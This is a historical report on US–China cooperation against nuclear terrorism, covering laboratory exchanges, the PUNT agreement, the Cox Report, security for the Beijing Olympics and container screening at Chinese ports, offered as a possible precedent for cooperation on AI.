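# US–China nuclear security cooperation against terrorism as a precedent for AI

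## The threat of nuclear terrorism and the institutions that worked on it

The United States and China worked together to keep nuclear and radioactive material away from terrorists and smugglers. Their cooperation grew out of scientific contacts in the 1980s and 1990s, and countering terrorism became one of its main purposes after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The two countries screened shipping containers at Chinese ports, replaced weapons-usable fuel in Chinese-designed research reactors, and built a nuclear security training centre in Beijing, which opened in March 2016. Official contacts lapsed after 2018, but experts outside government kept meeting.

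### Security, safety and arms control

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the body in the United Nations system that promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that it stays peaceful. Its *Objective and Essential Elements of a State's Nuclear Security Regime* (2013) gives the standard definition of nuclear security, which is preventing, detecting and responding to criminal or other intentional unauthorised acts that involve nuclear material, other radioactive material, or the sites and activities connected with them. The main examples are theft, sabotage and smuggling.

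Nuclear safety has the same ultimate aim as nuclear security, protecting people and the environment from radiation, but it deals with accidents and the risks of normal use, a distinction the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Series* makes explicitly. For example, a backup cooling pump is a safety measure, while an armed guard is a security measure. The two sometimes conflict. A door that locks itself will stop a thief but may also trap a worker fleeing a fire.

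Arms control, in which governments limit their own weapons, is also separate from nuclear security. The New START treaty held the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each until it expired in 2026. China has refused to join three-way arms control talks, arguing that its arsenal is far smaller. Nuclear security does not require settling that dispute, because a government can better protect its reactor fuel without giving up any warheads.

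Each state is solely responsible for its own nuclear security, but the IAEA also records that states recognize that security in one country may depend on how well others guard their material. The basic case for cooperation is that uranium stolen in one country can end up in a bomb in another. For material under a regulator's control, the IAEA's principles apply only to civil stocks, a limit that matters a good deal for China and the United States. Each government decides whether to extend the principles to its military stocks.

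### Three routes to an attack

Terrorists could try to set off a nuclear explosion, using either a stolen weapon or a crude homemade bomb, which specialists call an improvised nuclear device. They could sabotage a nuclear facility, for example by attacking a reactor or a store of spent fuel to release radioactivity, which requires no theft. Or they could spread radioactive material themselves. The best-known method is a "dirty bomb", an ordinary explosive packed with a radioactive source, but they could also expose people to radiation by hiding a source in a public place.

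The forms of nuclear terrorism differ enormously in difficulty and harm. A committee of the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, compared them in *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024). It judged a dirty bomb more likely than a nuclear explosion, because hospitals and industry use suitable radioactive sources, which are easier to obtain than the material for a nuclear bomb. A dirty bomb would be far less deadly, though it could still cause great economic damage and public fear. The committee reasoned that a terrorist group could cause a nuclear explosion only if a state were complicit or its controls failed, because states hold almost all of the weapons, material and expertise.

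It is uncertain how likely any of this is, and the committee did not foresee an imminent nuclear attack. A sceptical article in Global Security Review argues that no terrorist group has yet developed a nuclear device, and perhaps none ever seriously tried, so nobody can show that a given security programme prevented an attack. The same is true of everything the United States and China did together. Their work can be judged by the uranium removed or the guards trained, but hardly by the number of attacks prevented.

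Loss of control over radioactive material is well documented. The IAEA counted 4,626 incidents of radioactive material outside regulatory control between 1993 and 2025, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). The agency linked 359 of them, nearly 8%, to actual or probable trafficking or malicious use. The total includes unauthorised disposal as well as theft and attempted sale, so it reflects weak control over all kinds of radioactive material and is a poor measure of how close anyone has come to a bomb.

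### Why highly enriched uranium matters most

Natural uranium is less than 1% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a fast chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share. Low-enriched uranium (LEU) has less than 20%, and fuel for power reactors usually has 3 to 5%. LEU is not directly usable in a nuclear weapon. Highly enriched uranium (HEU) has 20% or more, and weapons-grade uranium has around 90%.

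HEU is the material of most concern because it works in the simplest kind of nuclear weapon, the gun-type bomb used on Hiroshima. In this design, an explosive charge drives together pieces of uranium that are each too small to sustain a chain reaction. Together they exceed the critical mass, and if they join quickly enough, they explode. Plutonium, the other main bomb material, does not work in this design because it emits too many stray neutrons, which start the reaction before the pieces have fully met. A plutonium bomb needs explosives arranged to squeeze the metal from all sides, which is much harder to achieve.

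Miles Pomper and Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress, two nonproliferation researchers, write in *The Little Known Success Story of U.S.-China Nuclear Security Cooperation* (2020) that specialists agree a terrorist group with enough money and organisation might be able to build a gun-type device. Highly enriched uranium (HEU) is also only weakly radioactive, so thieves could handle it in relative safety and the authorities would have trouble detecting it afterwards. A radiation detector at a port is therefore a second line of defence at best, and the surest place to stop a theft is the building where the uranium is kept.

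Some of those buildings are poorly protected. Research reactors, which produce neutrons for experiments, training and medical isotopes rather than electricity, often stand on university campuses, and some ran on HEU. One remedy is to redesign the reactor core to run on LEU, so that the site no longer holds material worth stealing for a bomb. The other is to guard the material better through material protection, control and accounting (MPC&A). Protection means fences, sensors and guards. Control means rules and devices that limit who can reach and move the material, which matters because the thief may be an employee. Accounting means measuring the material and keeping records, so that a missing quantity shows up at the next inventory. American and Chinese specialists worked on both remedies.

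### The American and Chinese institutions

The institutions involved, especially the Chinese ones, have confusingly similar names, and the two countries draw the line between civilian and military differently.

| Body | Character | Part in the work |
|---|---|---|
| US Department of Energy (DOE) | Civilian department that is also responsible for the nuclear weapons laboratories | Signed the main agreements with China |
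| National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) | Semi-autonomous agency within DOE, dating from 1999; maintains the US warhead stockpile and runs nonproliferation programmes | Ran most of the American side |
| Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia | US weapons laboratories with large unclassified programmes | Supplied many of the technical experts |
| Argonne | US civilian laboratory | Worked on reactor conversion |
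| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Civilian regulator | Advised on power plant safety and regulation |
| China Atomic Energy Authority (CAEA) | Civilian government agency | NNSA's main official counterpart |
| China Institute of Atomic Energy (CIAE) | Civilian laboratory in Beijing | Main technical partner |
| China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP) | Military; China's nuclear weapons laboratory, centred on Mianyang in Sichuan | Partner in the 1990s only |
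| Institute of Applied Physics and Computational Mathematics (IAPCM) | Military; the Beijing institute that does theoretical work on warheads for CAEP | Later took part in unofficial workshops |
| Commission of Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense (COSTIND) | Military side of the Chinese programme | Handled official contacts with the weapons complex in the 1990s |

Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997 and travelled to China about forty times, describes this institutional history in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026). CIAE had contributed to the Chinese bomb in the 1950s and 1960s, but it had done no weapons research since 1970, and weapons work had passed to what is now CAEP. When Hecker first visited CIAE in 1994, its president seemed proud of never having worked for the military programme.

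In the United States, by contrast, NNSA maintains the country's warheads and also pays for locks and sensors at foreign civilian sites, using many of the same laboratories for both jobs. So for most of the period, experts from American weapons laboratories worked with Chinese civilians, while their Chinese counterparts in weapons work were outside the official programme. For example, *Ten Years of Successful Bilateral Cooperation on Nuclear Safeguards and Security* (Peterson, Therios and colleagues, 2015), a joint paper from the height of the cooperation, lists authors from NNSA, Argonne, a private contractor, CAEA and CIAE, but none from CAEP.

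That absence stems from an exchange between the two countries' weapons laboratories, which began in the mid-1990s and collapsed in 1999 amid American accusations of espionage.

### The PUNT agreement

An agreement on the peaceful uses of nuclear technology, known as PUNT, was the legal basis for most of the civilian work. Some writers date it to 1997 and others to 1998 because there were two documents.

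On 29 October 1997, in Washington, Energy Secretary Federico Peña signed the Department of Energy's *Agreement of Intent on Cooperation Concerning Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Technology* with China's State Planning Commission, an economic planning body. It contained a short list of topics and an undertaking to conclude a further agreement that would govern the work. That further agreement, PUNT proper, was concluded in Beijing on 29 June 1998, according to the preamble to a later treaty between the two governments, *Treaties and Other International Acts Series 15-1029*.

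Arian Pregenzer, a senior scientist at Sandia, gives the earlier date in *Technical Cooperation in U.S. – China Relations* (2011), citing the agreement of intent in a footnote. An NNSA announcement published in the Los Alamos Daily Post, *US, China Hold Joint Meeting to Discuss Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Technology*, gives the later date. The correct date for the binding text is 1998.

The broader nuclear cooperation agreement of July 1985, often called the "123 agreement" after a section of the US Atomic Energy Act, is separate from both documents. American law requires an agreement of that type before companies can export reactors or nuclear material. The one with China took almost 13 years to come into operation, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* recounts. It did so in March 1998, three months before PUNT opened the way for joint technical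 work.

The text that the Department of Energy (1998) signed is mainly about power reactors. Its longest list runs through reactor physics, plant safety, instrumentation, ageing and decommissioning. Security comes in a single item further down, which covers:

- export control of nuclear materials, equipment and technologies;
- material protection, control and accounting;
- physical security;
- technology for international safeguards, the inspections and measurements that check whether a state is diverting civil material to weapons.

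The reactor topics include reduced-enrichment fuel for research reactors, which was not in the 1997 list. The word "terrorism" appears nowhere. When counterterrorism became urgent three years later, officials could fit much of the new work under headings their predecessors had written for energy and nonproliferation.

Under the agreement, a Joint Coordinating Committee, meeting alternately in China and the United States, approved proposals and reviewed progress. Each side had one vote, so either could block a project. Working groups could handle the detail, and every joint project needed its own written arrangement on scope, schedule, costs and liability. Each side paid its own costs unless they agreed otherwise, and all activity depended on available staff and money. Specialist teams could visit only civil nuclear sites and non-nuclear ones, and each visit needed the host's written consent.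 The agreement therefore gave neither side a right to inspect the other's sites or any access to its weapons complex.

PUNT had an initial term of five years and renewed automatically for further five-year terms unless one side gave at least six months' notice. Either side could also end it at any time with a year's notice. Automatic renewal meant that the two governments did not need to make a new political decision every five years, but it did not oblige them to meet or fund anything. The Department of Energy now lists the agreement as expired but gives no date.

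In 2011 Pregenzer described a wide range of activity under PUNT. CIAE and CAEA were the partners for material protection, and China's environmental protection agency joined them for work on radioactive sources. China's customs administration took part in port detection and export control. The two governments added a separate agreement for the Beijing training centre, the Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* and the Chinese government, with NNSA acting for the United States and CAEA for China.

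### What changed after 11 September 2001

American interest in Chinese nuclear security predated the September 2001 attacks. In the early 1990s the main worry was that a state would lose control, as the Soviet Union just had, or sell nuclear technology abroad. Hecker went to China in 1994 partly to find out whether its weapons complex faced dangers like those he had seen in Russia. The 2001 hijackers used no nuclear or radioactive material, but they showed that a non-state group could organise mass killing on American soil, and Washington gave higher priority to the risk of such a group obtaining HEU. In January 2004 Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham signed an agreement with China on countering nuclear terrorism.

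When Hecker raised nuclear terrorism with Chinese experts in 2004, they told him it was not a problem in China. They thought it was improbable and mostly a concern for other countries. Hecker recalls that it took several visits and workshops to change their minds. The approach of the 2008 Beijing Olympics helped create the shared sense of threat that made cooperation possible, because it gave China an event of its own to protect. Chinese opinion was less uniform than the experts' first answer suggests, since Hu Side, a former head of CAEP, had already asked in January 2004 about joint work on security for the Games.

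The United States and China now discuss the misuse of artificial intelligence by terrorists and criminals. Their work against nuclear terrorism is one of the few cases in which rival powers cooperated in practical ways against a threat from non-state actors. Accounts of that work vary with their date. In early 2014 the Jamestown Foundation's *China-US WMD Cooperation* called the joint effort "substantial if quiet", and in 2020 Pomper and Dalnoki-Veress still presented reactor conversion as a continuing success despite disputes over trade and the South China Sea. By July 2026 Hecker was describing military and technical cooperation in the nuclear field as "essentially nonexistent". How much this record can teach people attempting similar cooperation on AI depends on whether the nuclear work survived rivalry, as its admirers have said, or flourished only while the rivalry was mild.

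## From the weapons laboratories to civilian institutes, 1994–2008

The formal exchange between American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories began in 1995, collapsed in 1999 and never resumed. Starting in 2004, the two governments rebuilt the exchange's security work around Chinese civilian institutes.

### Early visits and the request for warhead locks

Harold Agnew, who directed Los Alamos until 1979, visited China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur in the early 1980s as a private citizen. The Chinese let him walk through the test tunnels and take home rock cores, which Los Alamos analysed. His hosts also asked for American help with permissive action links, electronic code locks that stop anyone without authorisation from detonating a warhead. Agnew passed the request to Washington, but DOE officials refused, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow such help. Hecker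 recalls that Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted.

Such a lock guards against terrorists as well as rogue officers, because a stolen warhead is much less useful without the code. By 1994 Los Alamos scientists suspected that Russia had given China the help Washington had refused. They also concluded that China kept its warheads safe mainly through strict handling rules, with few safety features in the weapons themselves. For example, the designs apparently did not rule out a significant nuclear yield if a warhead's conventional explosive accidentally detonated at one point. They thought this left the weapons vulnerable to accidents and terrorists.

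Five Americans toured Lop Nur and several Chinese weapons sites in June 1990. Two were weapons scientists, and their hosts knew that the other three had links to intelligence analysis. According to Yanliang Pan's 2026 account in the Foreign Service Journal, what the visitors learned about the geology and depth of the tunnels later helped the United States estimate the yields of Chinese weapons more precisely. Both countries therefore gained military information from these contacts, a point largely missing from the American debate of 1999.

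### The visits of 1994

In February 1994 a Chinese delegation toured Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia. It included General Qian Shaojun of COSTIND, the military body that oversaw the Chinese weapons programme, and Hu Side, who was about to become head of CAEP, the Chinese weapons laboratory. The delegation asked to see the Nevada Test Site in return for the American visit to Lop Nur, but DOE refused.

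Hecker returned to Beijing in March and found nuclear safety and security at CIAE, the civilian institute, "lax or non-existent". In October he took four Los Alamos colleagues to CAEP's main site at Mianyang. The facilities were primitive but the hosts were candid, and the Americans learned far more about the Chinese weapons establishment than any earlier visitors had. But Hecker learned only later that on 7 October, that same week, CAEP had tested a nuclear device at Lop Nur to prove the principles of a more advanced warhead.

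Yang Fujia, the physicist who had arranged most of the earlier visits, advised Hecker that there should be "no mixing" of scientific and official visits to China. He explained that a visiting scientist could deal directly with CAEP, whose director had authority to approve foreign visits, while a visiting official had to go through COSTIND.

The Chinese hosts proposed eight topics for joint work, only one of which concerned proliferation and safeguarding nuclear materials. The others included accelerators, lasers, shock waves, computational physics and the commercial use of laboratory technology. Hecker recommended to DOE that the laboratories begin with basic science to build trust, and that they also work on nuclear material control, warhead safety and converting defence work to civilian use.

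### How Washington narrowed the programme

In July 1994 Robert Einhorn, a deputy assistant secretary of state, asked the Department of Energy to set up contacts between American and Chinese weapons scientists. According to Nancy Prindle's *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (1998), his letter suggested limiting the contacts at first to arms control and nonproliferation and adding other topics case by case. Officials from six agencies, including the Pentagon and the National Security Council, oversaw the exchange, and the State Department chaired the group.

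Hecker found this bureaucracy "stifling" and blames it for weakening the ties formed in 1994, because it kept the laboratories from following up the scientific topics that interested CAEP. Most of Washington worried about Chinese espionage and possible Chinese links to Pakistan's and North Korea's missile and nuclear programmes. Prindle, who managed Sandia's China programmes, gives a milder account, in which close official oversight gave the unofficial exchange its authority. Unlike in the much larger Russian programme, each side contributed its own share and the United States sent no money to China.

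DOE also brought in its non-weapons laboratories, and the Chinese responded by bringing in CIAE. Hecker regretted the change because it diluted the contact between weapons scientists. The change also gave the Americans a civilian partner they could work with again after contact with CAEP ended.

China set limits of its own. In 1996 the Americans proposed a joint study of seismic signals from mining, to help experts tell mine blasts from nuclear tests. CAEP declined because the subject was outside its remit. The Northwest Institute of Nuclear Technology, which had run China's nuclear tests, declined because the data might reveal the yields of past tests.

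The programme held five major workshops in 1996 and 1997. *The Impact of Government Restructuring on Chinese Nuclear Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policymaking* (Wen Hsu, 1999) lists their subjects as test-ban monitoring, the protection and accounting of nuclear material, cooperative monitoring, atmospheric science and export control. Eighteen CAEP scientists travelled 28 hours from Mianyang to attend the export control workshop in Beijing in August 1997. Prindle reports that the US embassy valued the event as the "only inroad" into the military side of the Chinese nuclear complex.

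### The June 1998 demonstration

The largest project was a week-long joint demonstration of material protection, control and accounting (MPC&A) in June 1998 at CIAE's safeguards laboratory outside Beijing. CIAE, CAEP and the three American weapons laboratories took part. They aimed to show Chinese officials and nuclear industry managers how separate technologies could work together to protect a store of nuclear material.

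The teams equipped a vault-like room that held real nuclear material. China supplied the building, the material and the assay instruments, which measure material in a closed container by counting the neutrons it gives off. The United States supplied the sensors, a computer to control entry and display alarms, and the accounting software. Scientists from CAEP, Los Alamos and Sandia had worked together on the specifications.

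The laboratories meant the demonstration as a first step. They were discussing a first installation at a working nuclear site, and had agreed to start work in November 1998 on a system for tracking nuclear material in transit. The demonstration secured only one room, but it showed that the weapons laboratories could carry out a practical security project together.

### The Cox Report

On 18 June 1998, the same month as the demonstration, the US House of Representatives created a select committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican. It first examined whether American satellite companies had passed missile technology to China when they used Chinese rockets. In October the committee widened its inquiry to include the nuclear weapons laboratories.

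The reason was that in 1995 a Chinese informant walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had detailed information on the W-88, a modern American warhead for submarine-launched missiles. The evidence covered seven American warheads in all, and investigators suspected that China's information had come from DOE's laboratories.

The committee's five Republicans and four Democrats unanimously approved the classified report in December 1998. A declassified version followed in three volumes on 25 May 1999, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions*. The committee concluded that China had stolen design information on America's most advanced thermonuclear weapons and could use elements of it in its next long-range missiles. One of its 38 recommendations asked five departments and agencies to have their inspectors general examine the risks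 of scientific exchanges between China and the national laboratories, but did not call for a ban on the exchanges.

The issue was already highly controversial by then. On 6 March 1999 the New York Times reported that China had stolen nuclear secrets from Los Alamos, and two days later the government announced that it had fired a scientist there, Wen Ho Lee. Prosecutors never charged Lee with espionage, but they persuaded a judge to order him held in solitary confinement. He eventually pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologised for his treatment. The Times later conceded that its coverage had fallen short of its standards. Hecker does not accept the espionage story, but he calls Lee's security violations "egregious".

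### What the intelligence agencies and the Stanford critics concluded

The Clinton administration had the intelligence agencies assess the damage. A panel of outside experts under Admiral David Jeremiah, including the former national security adviser Brent Scowcroft, reviewed their work. Hecker credits the findings to the panel, but the CIA's *Introductory Note from the Review Panel* (1999) shows that the agencies wrote the assessment.

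US intelligence agencies confirmed that China had obtained classified information through espionage that probably accelerated its nuclear weapons development, according to the Arms Control Association's *Key Findings of the Intelligence Community Damage Assessment*. China had run an ambitious effort to collect American nuclear weapons technology since at least the late 1970s, and the national laboratories were among its targets. But the agencies thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American warheads. They saw no sign that it had yet modernised its deployed missile force as a result.

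Hecker reports that the panel urged the government not to abandon scientific contacts and recommended a separate study of their costs and benefits. By June 1999, the Carnegie Endowment (1999) was complaining that the assessment had been "lost in the political firestorm".

In December 1999 Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, working with Stanford University, published a longer critique. They found that the Cox committee had got some important facts wrong and drawn unwarranted conclusions. They also objected that readers of the report could not tell how much China had learned by spying and how much from open sources. The committee had suggested that American and Chinese weapons scientists in the laboratory exchange were meeting without controls. Marco Di Capua (1999) replied in *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* that elaborate controls had been in place from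 the start.

These critics had interests of their own. Di Capua's paper came from Livermore, one of the laboratories under attack, and Wolfgang Panofsky had advised China on its first large particle accelerator. But the timing partly supports them. The informant delivered the W-88 evidence in 1995, and the exchange held its first workshops in January 1996, so the workshops and joint projects cannot have been the source of that leak. It could still have come from the looser visits of the 1980s and early 1990s. The Washington Times (2008) reported that the FBI had still not identified the source after more than a decade of investigation. The public evidence therefore shows that China spied on the American weapons programme, but not that it did so through the exchange.

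### Why contact stopped

Some senior officials tried to protect the exchange. Energy Secretary Bill Richardson promised in April 1999 to "fight any proposal to close off our science", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Spying by China Ongoing in U.S., Panel Chief Says*. When the declassified report appeared, the White House said it did not agree with all of the committee's analysis.

They did not succeed. American agencies and members of Congress strongly discouraged contact with China, and the Chinese government broke off all contact with DOE's laboratories for several years. Accounts differ on who ended the exchange. Nextgov's *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (2014) describes a cancellation after the committee's allegations, while Hecker writes at one point that the Chinese government terminated the collaboration. Probably neither government wanted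 to continue by then, because the Americans feared losing more secrets and the Chinese had been publicly accused of theft.

The break ended official contact between the laboratories, but other exchanges continued. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept working with Chinese regulators, and one of its commissioners visited China in spring 2001. CAEP's experts still met American academics, including the Stanford political scientist John Lewis.

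Hsu, a Sandia analyst who had worked on the exchange, argued in late 1999 that ending it was a mistake. Hsu reasoned that arms control work deals mainly with tracking materials and checking procedures, so the risk of giving away secrets was low and manageable. Hsu also wrote that a community of arms control experts was "difficult to build, but easy to undo", and that cutting contact would weaken the few such experts in the Chinese military.

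CAEP kept working with Russia's weapons institutes after the Americans withdrew. That cooperation had begun in about 1992, and a June 2020 letter from CAEP's president described it as continuing. Hecker's review of Russian sources found a great deal of joint science relevant to nuclear weapons, but little on nuclear security, smuggling or terrorism. The American withdrawal therefore removed the partner most interested in securing the Chinese weapons programme, while doing little to isolate it.

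### General Qian's conditions

In January 2004 Hecker met Hu Side in Beijing, who favoured resuming work with the American weapons laboratories. But China had officially suspended the cooperation, so a senior DOE official had to write to General Qian to propose restarting it. Qian was a former commander of the Lop Nur test site and one of the Chinese military's leading voices on arms control. Linton Brooks, the head of NNSA, had already sent such a letter in late 2003, but Qian wanted another stating that the past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial.

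Brooks favoured resuming the work and could get others in the Bush administration to agree to the word "legal". But officials would not put in writing that the exchange had benefited the United States, because the Cox Report had left the impression that China had gained at American expense. Cox was also still influential among Republicans and became chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. After several failed attempts in 2005 and 2006, Brooks told Hecker that the Chinese would just have to get over it.

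Hu explained why Qian would not yield. Chinese media had widely repeated the accusation that the country's weapons scientists depended on stolen American designs, and much of the public believed it. Even family and friends seemed to doubt the achievements of men who had spent their careers on a secret national project. The government tried to repair the damage with medals and a well-publicised ceremony. A letter from Washington calling the cooperation beneficial would have helped restore the scientists' reputations, but it would have been hard to reconcile with a report that the bipartisan Cox committee had approved unanimously.

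This account of the negotiations is based on Hecker's conversations with Hu and Brooks. It is consistent with the outcome, since neither the Bush nor the Obama administration met the conditions, although Obama had supported resuming laboratory exchanges when he was a candidate in 2008.

The quarrel over the letter's wording was probably not the only barrier, because the two sides also wanted to cooperate on different things. Hu told Hecker in July 2004 that only about 100 of CAEP's 20,000 employees worked on MPC&A and related subjects. The laboratory's main job was to maintain nuclear weapons without testing them. It wanted joint work in basic science, which would be cheaper than building up the field alone. Washington was willing to discuss security and terrorism but wary of anything that might improve Chinese weapons.

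### The civilian restart

The statement of intent that Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham signed in January 2004 avoided the dispute because it didn't require anyone to pass judgement on the 1990s. It was between DOE and CAEA, the civilian agency, under the existing PUNT agreement, and the Chinese participants were under instructions not to use the term "lab-to-lab". According to *U.S. China Radiological Security Cooperation in Preparation for the 2008 Beijing Olympic Games*, a joint paper by American and Chinese officials and experts (Chong, Zhu and colleagues), the statement added the security of radioactive sources to the list of joint subjects and linked the work to counterterrorism.

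The first major result was another demonstration at CIAE, in 2005. Hecker places it in May, but Edward Lanfranco (2005), in *U.S. Works With China On Nuke Security*, reported from Beijing on 1 November that it was running from Monday to Friday of that week. Lanfranco's report is better evidence for the date because he wrote it at the time.

Pregenzer records that American and Chinese specialists evaluated the physical protection of two CIAE facilities and built an outdoor test field for sensors. They also held workshops on finding weaknesses in a site's defences and on measuring nuclear material without opening its container. NNSA left behind nearly $6 million of security technology as a model that China could copy without buying American equipment.

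The weapons laboratories had held a smaller demonstration at the same institute in 1998, and a 2014 policy brief from Pacific Forum, a research institute, counts the 2005 event as the second. Brooks, however, told reporters that the 2005 demonstration was, as far as he knew, the first of its kind in China or anywhere else. The main difference was that CAEP had helped run the 1998 demonstration, while the Chinese partners in 2005 were civilian. The United States and China had no military nuclear relationship at the time of the second event.

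During the demonstration, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the cooperation "fruitful" but dismissed American accusations about Chinese nuclear exports as irresponsible and objected to US sanctions on Chinese companies. These disputes did not stop the joint project, perhaps because it concerned equipment at a Chinese civilian site and required neither government to change its position on exports.

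### Radioactive sources and the Beijing Olympics

In November 2006 NNSA and CAEA agreed to secure radioactive sources before the 2008 Olympic Games, after reviewing similar work for the 2004 Athens Games. Terrorists could use such sources in a dirty bomb but not in a nuclear explosive, so the project involved few military secrets.

Two working groups divided the task. Sandia and CIAE led the group that improved the protection of sources still in use or in storage. Los Alamos and China's environmental protection agency led the group that removed unwanted ones. They chose sites by how radioactive the sources were and how close they were to Olympic venues.

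At each site due for better protection, the specialists first described the attackers it should be able to withstand. They then modelled how well its defences would detect intruders, delay them and bring guards in time, and used the results to choose improvements such as infrared sensors, door switches, alarm panels and access controls. For removing radioactive sources, the Americans supplied shielded containers of a type they used at home. One site was an abandoned hospital that still had the head of a radiotherapy machine with the source inside.

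The pilot project covered government facilities in Beijing. In September 2007 the two sides extended the work to commercial sites and to Tianjin and Qingdao, which also had Olympic venues. China's Ministry of Public Security had issued stricter security requirements in June, which made facilities more willing to take part.

Published counts of the protected sites differ. Hecker gives 11 facilities at eight sites, while Pregenzer gives seven sites. The figures in Chong and colleagues suggest why:

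| Phase | Facilities with better protection | Sites where these stood | Sites from which sources were removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot project in Beijing | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| Expansion to Tianjin and Qingdao, with more sites in Beijing | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| Total | 11 | 8 | 22 |

The expansion plan called for seven sites, and the teams finished seven facilities at six sites. Pregenzer's figure most likely covers only that phase, so Hecker's is the better total. The protected facilities held more than 7 million curies of radioactivity. The removed sources held about 32,000 curies, less than 0.5% as much, so most of the radioactive material stayed where it was, under better protection.

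The IAEA also took part in the project, observing the working groups' first meeting and helping to develop the training courses. Its own work with the Chinese authorities on radiological security for the Games lasted 18 months, according to its *Joint Actions Helping to Bolster Nuclear Security*.

In June 2008 The Washington Times reported that counterintelligence officials, who remembered the earlier loss of warhead secrets, were worried about sending a US nuclear emergency team to China. The two governments nevertheless extended their work after the Beijing Olympics to radiological sources throughout China, as *U.S.-China Radiological Source Security Project* (2009) describes, and in the following decade they built the Beijing training centre.

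### What the change of partner left out

The civilian institutes could take over the training, the equipment and the work on radioactive sources, but they could not give the Americans access to China's nuclear weapons or military stocks of bomb material, where a theft would be most dangerous. In 2011 Pregenzer noted that cooperation had so far dealt with civilian uses and suggested exchanging advice on the security of weapons too. In 2014 Hui Zhang, a physicist who studies China's nuclear policies, proposed resuming laboratory exchanges with less sensitive subjects, Nextgov reported. The weapons laboratories have still not resumed their exchange. Hecker sees similarities to the Cox Report in recent congressional criticism of DOE's research with China.

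Some of the benefit may have reached the Chinese weapons complex indirectly, since CAEP could learn from CIAE. Hecker believes that the joint work greatly improved security at all Chinese nuclear sites, but he is unsure how much the military side adopted because the direct connection had ended. The more cautious statement is easier to defend, because American specialists could see the new sensors at CIAE and the irradiation plants but had no comparable view of Mianyang after 1999.

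## Screening containers at Shanghai, Shenzhen and Hong Kong

From 2002 the two countries' customs services also worked together under two American programmes to stop terrorists from shipping nuclear material through Chinese ports. Under the Container Security Initiative, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) picks out suspicious containers bound for the United States and asks the host country to inspect them before loading. Under the Megaports Initiative, NNSA installed radiation detectors at foreign ports so that local customs officers could check as much traffic as possible, wherever it was going. Hong Kong, Shanghai and Shenzhen all joined the Container Security Initiative, but NNSA equipped only one port in China, Yangshan in Shanghai.

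### How the Container Security Initiative works

U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) launched the Container Security Initiative in January 2002. Terrorists had never sent a bomb by container, but the opportunity was obvious, since about 11 million containers arrived at American seaports in 2005. In October 2001 Italian port authorities had found a stowaway with a laptop, a satellite phone and airport security passes in a container fitted with a bed and a toilet. CBP's *Container Security Initiative 2006–2011 Strategic Plan* (2006) describes the case and cites an estimate that a 12-day closure to find an undetonated weapon at one American port would cost about $58 billion. Inspecting containers on arrival might also be too late, because a bomb could go off in the harbour.

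The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has reviewed the initiative several times. The procedure in GAO's *Maritime Cargo Security* (2025) is much the same as in the 2006 plan:

1. The shipping line sends CBP details of the cargo at least 24 hours before loading it at the foreign port. CBP has enforced this "24-hour rule" since 2003, and since 2009 importers have had to supply further details, such as the country of origin.
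2. CBP's Automated Targeting System compares the details with intelligence and law enforcement records. It applies hundreds of rules and gives each shipment a risk score.
3. CBP officers, usually posted at the foreign port, review the scores and refer high-risk shipments to the host country's customs service. Sometimes the hosts can clear up the suspicion by correcting a mistake in the paperwork.
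4. If they cannot, host officers scan the container with X-rays or gamma rays, which produce an image of the contents, and check it for radiation. If the results look suspicious, CBP asks them to open it.
5. If the hosts refuse, CBP can issue a "do not load" order, which keeps the container off any ship bound for the United States, or it can mark the container for inspection on arrival.

American officers have no power to search a container in Shanghai, but they do not need it because US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) controls access to the American market. The exporter generally pays for the inspection. CBP argued that this cost about the same as an inspection in the United States and caused less delay, since containers usually wait at the port before loading.

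### How the three ports joined

Hong Kong, which has a customs service separate from the mainland's, joined first. Its customs commissioner, Raymond Wong, signed a declaration of principles with Robert Bonner, the head of US Customs, on 23 September 2002. The Hong Kong Government's *Hong Kong supports US Container Security Initiative* (2002) records two months of consultation with shipping companies and terminal operators, and a promise that the programme would not make the port less efficient. Hong Kong was then the world's busiest container port and had a strong commercial interest in keeping cargo moving smoothly to the United States. The programme began operating in Hong Kong on 5 May 2003, according to a list of starting dates from the American Institute in Taiwan, the unofficial US mission there.

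When they met at Crawford, Texas, on 25 October 2002, Presidents George W. Bush and Jiang Zemin agreed in principle that the mainland would join. As Marine Link's *China Joins CSI* (2003) reported, Bonner and the head of Chinese customs, Mou Xinsheng, signed a declaration in Beijing on 29 July 2003 covering Shanghai and Shenzhen. Shanghai became the programme's 36th working port in April 2005, and Shenzhen followed later that year.

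The mainland took 21 months to go from signature to first screening, compared with less than eight in Hong Kong. One likely reason is that having a team of American officers work inside a mainland port was more sensitive. CBP officers would target the containers, but Shanghai customs officials would be responsible for screening them, according to the American announcement, *Shanghai Joins Container Security Initiative* (2005). Mou called the project "a good start" for cooperation between the two services. In 2010 they signed a broader memorandum on supply chain security, which David Aguilar, CBP's deputy commissioner, said would let them collaborate on standards (*US CBP and China Sign MOU to Enhance Supply Chain Security* (2010)).

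### How Megaports works

The Container Security Initiative depends on judging which containers look suspicious. A smuggler with clean paperwork and a trusted shipper might never attract attention, and the programme covers only cargo bound for the United States. NNSA set up Megaports in 2003 to check containers for radiation regardless of their paperwork or destination.

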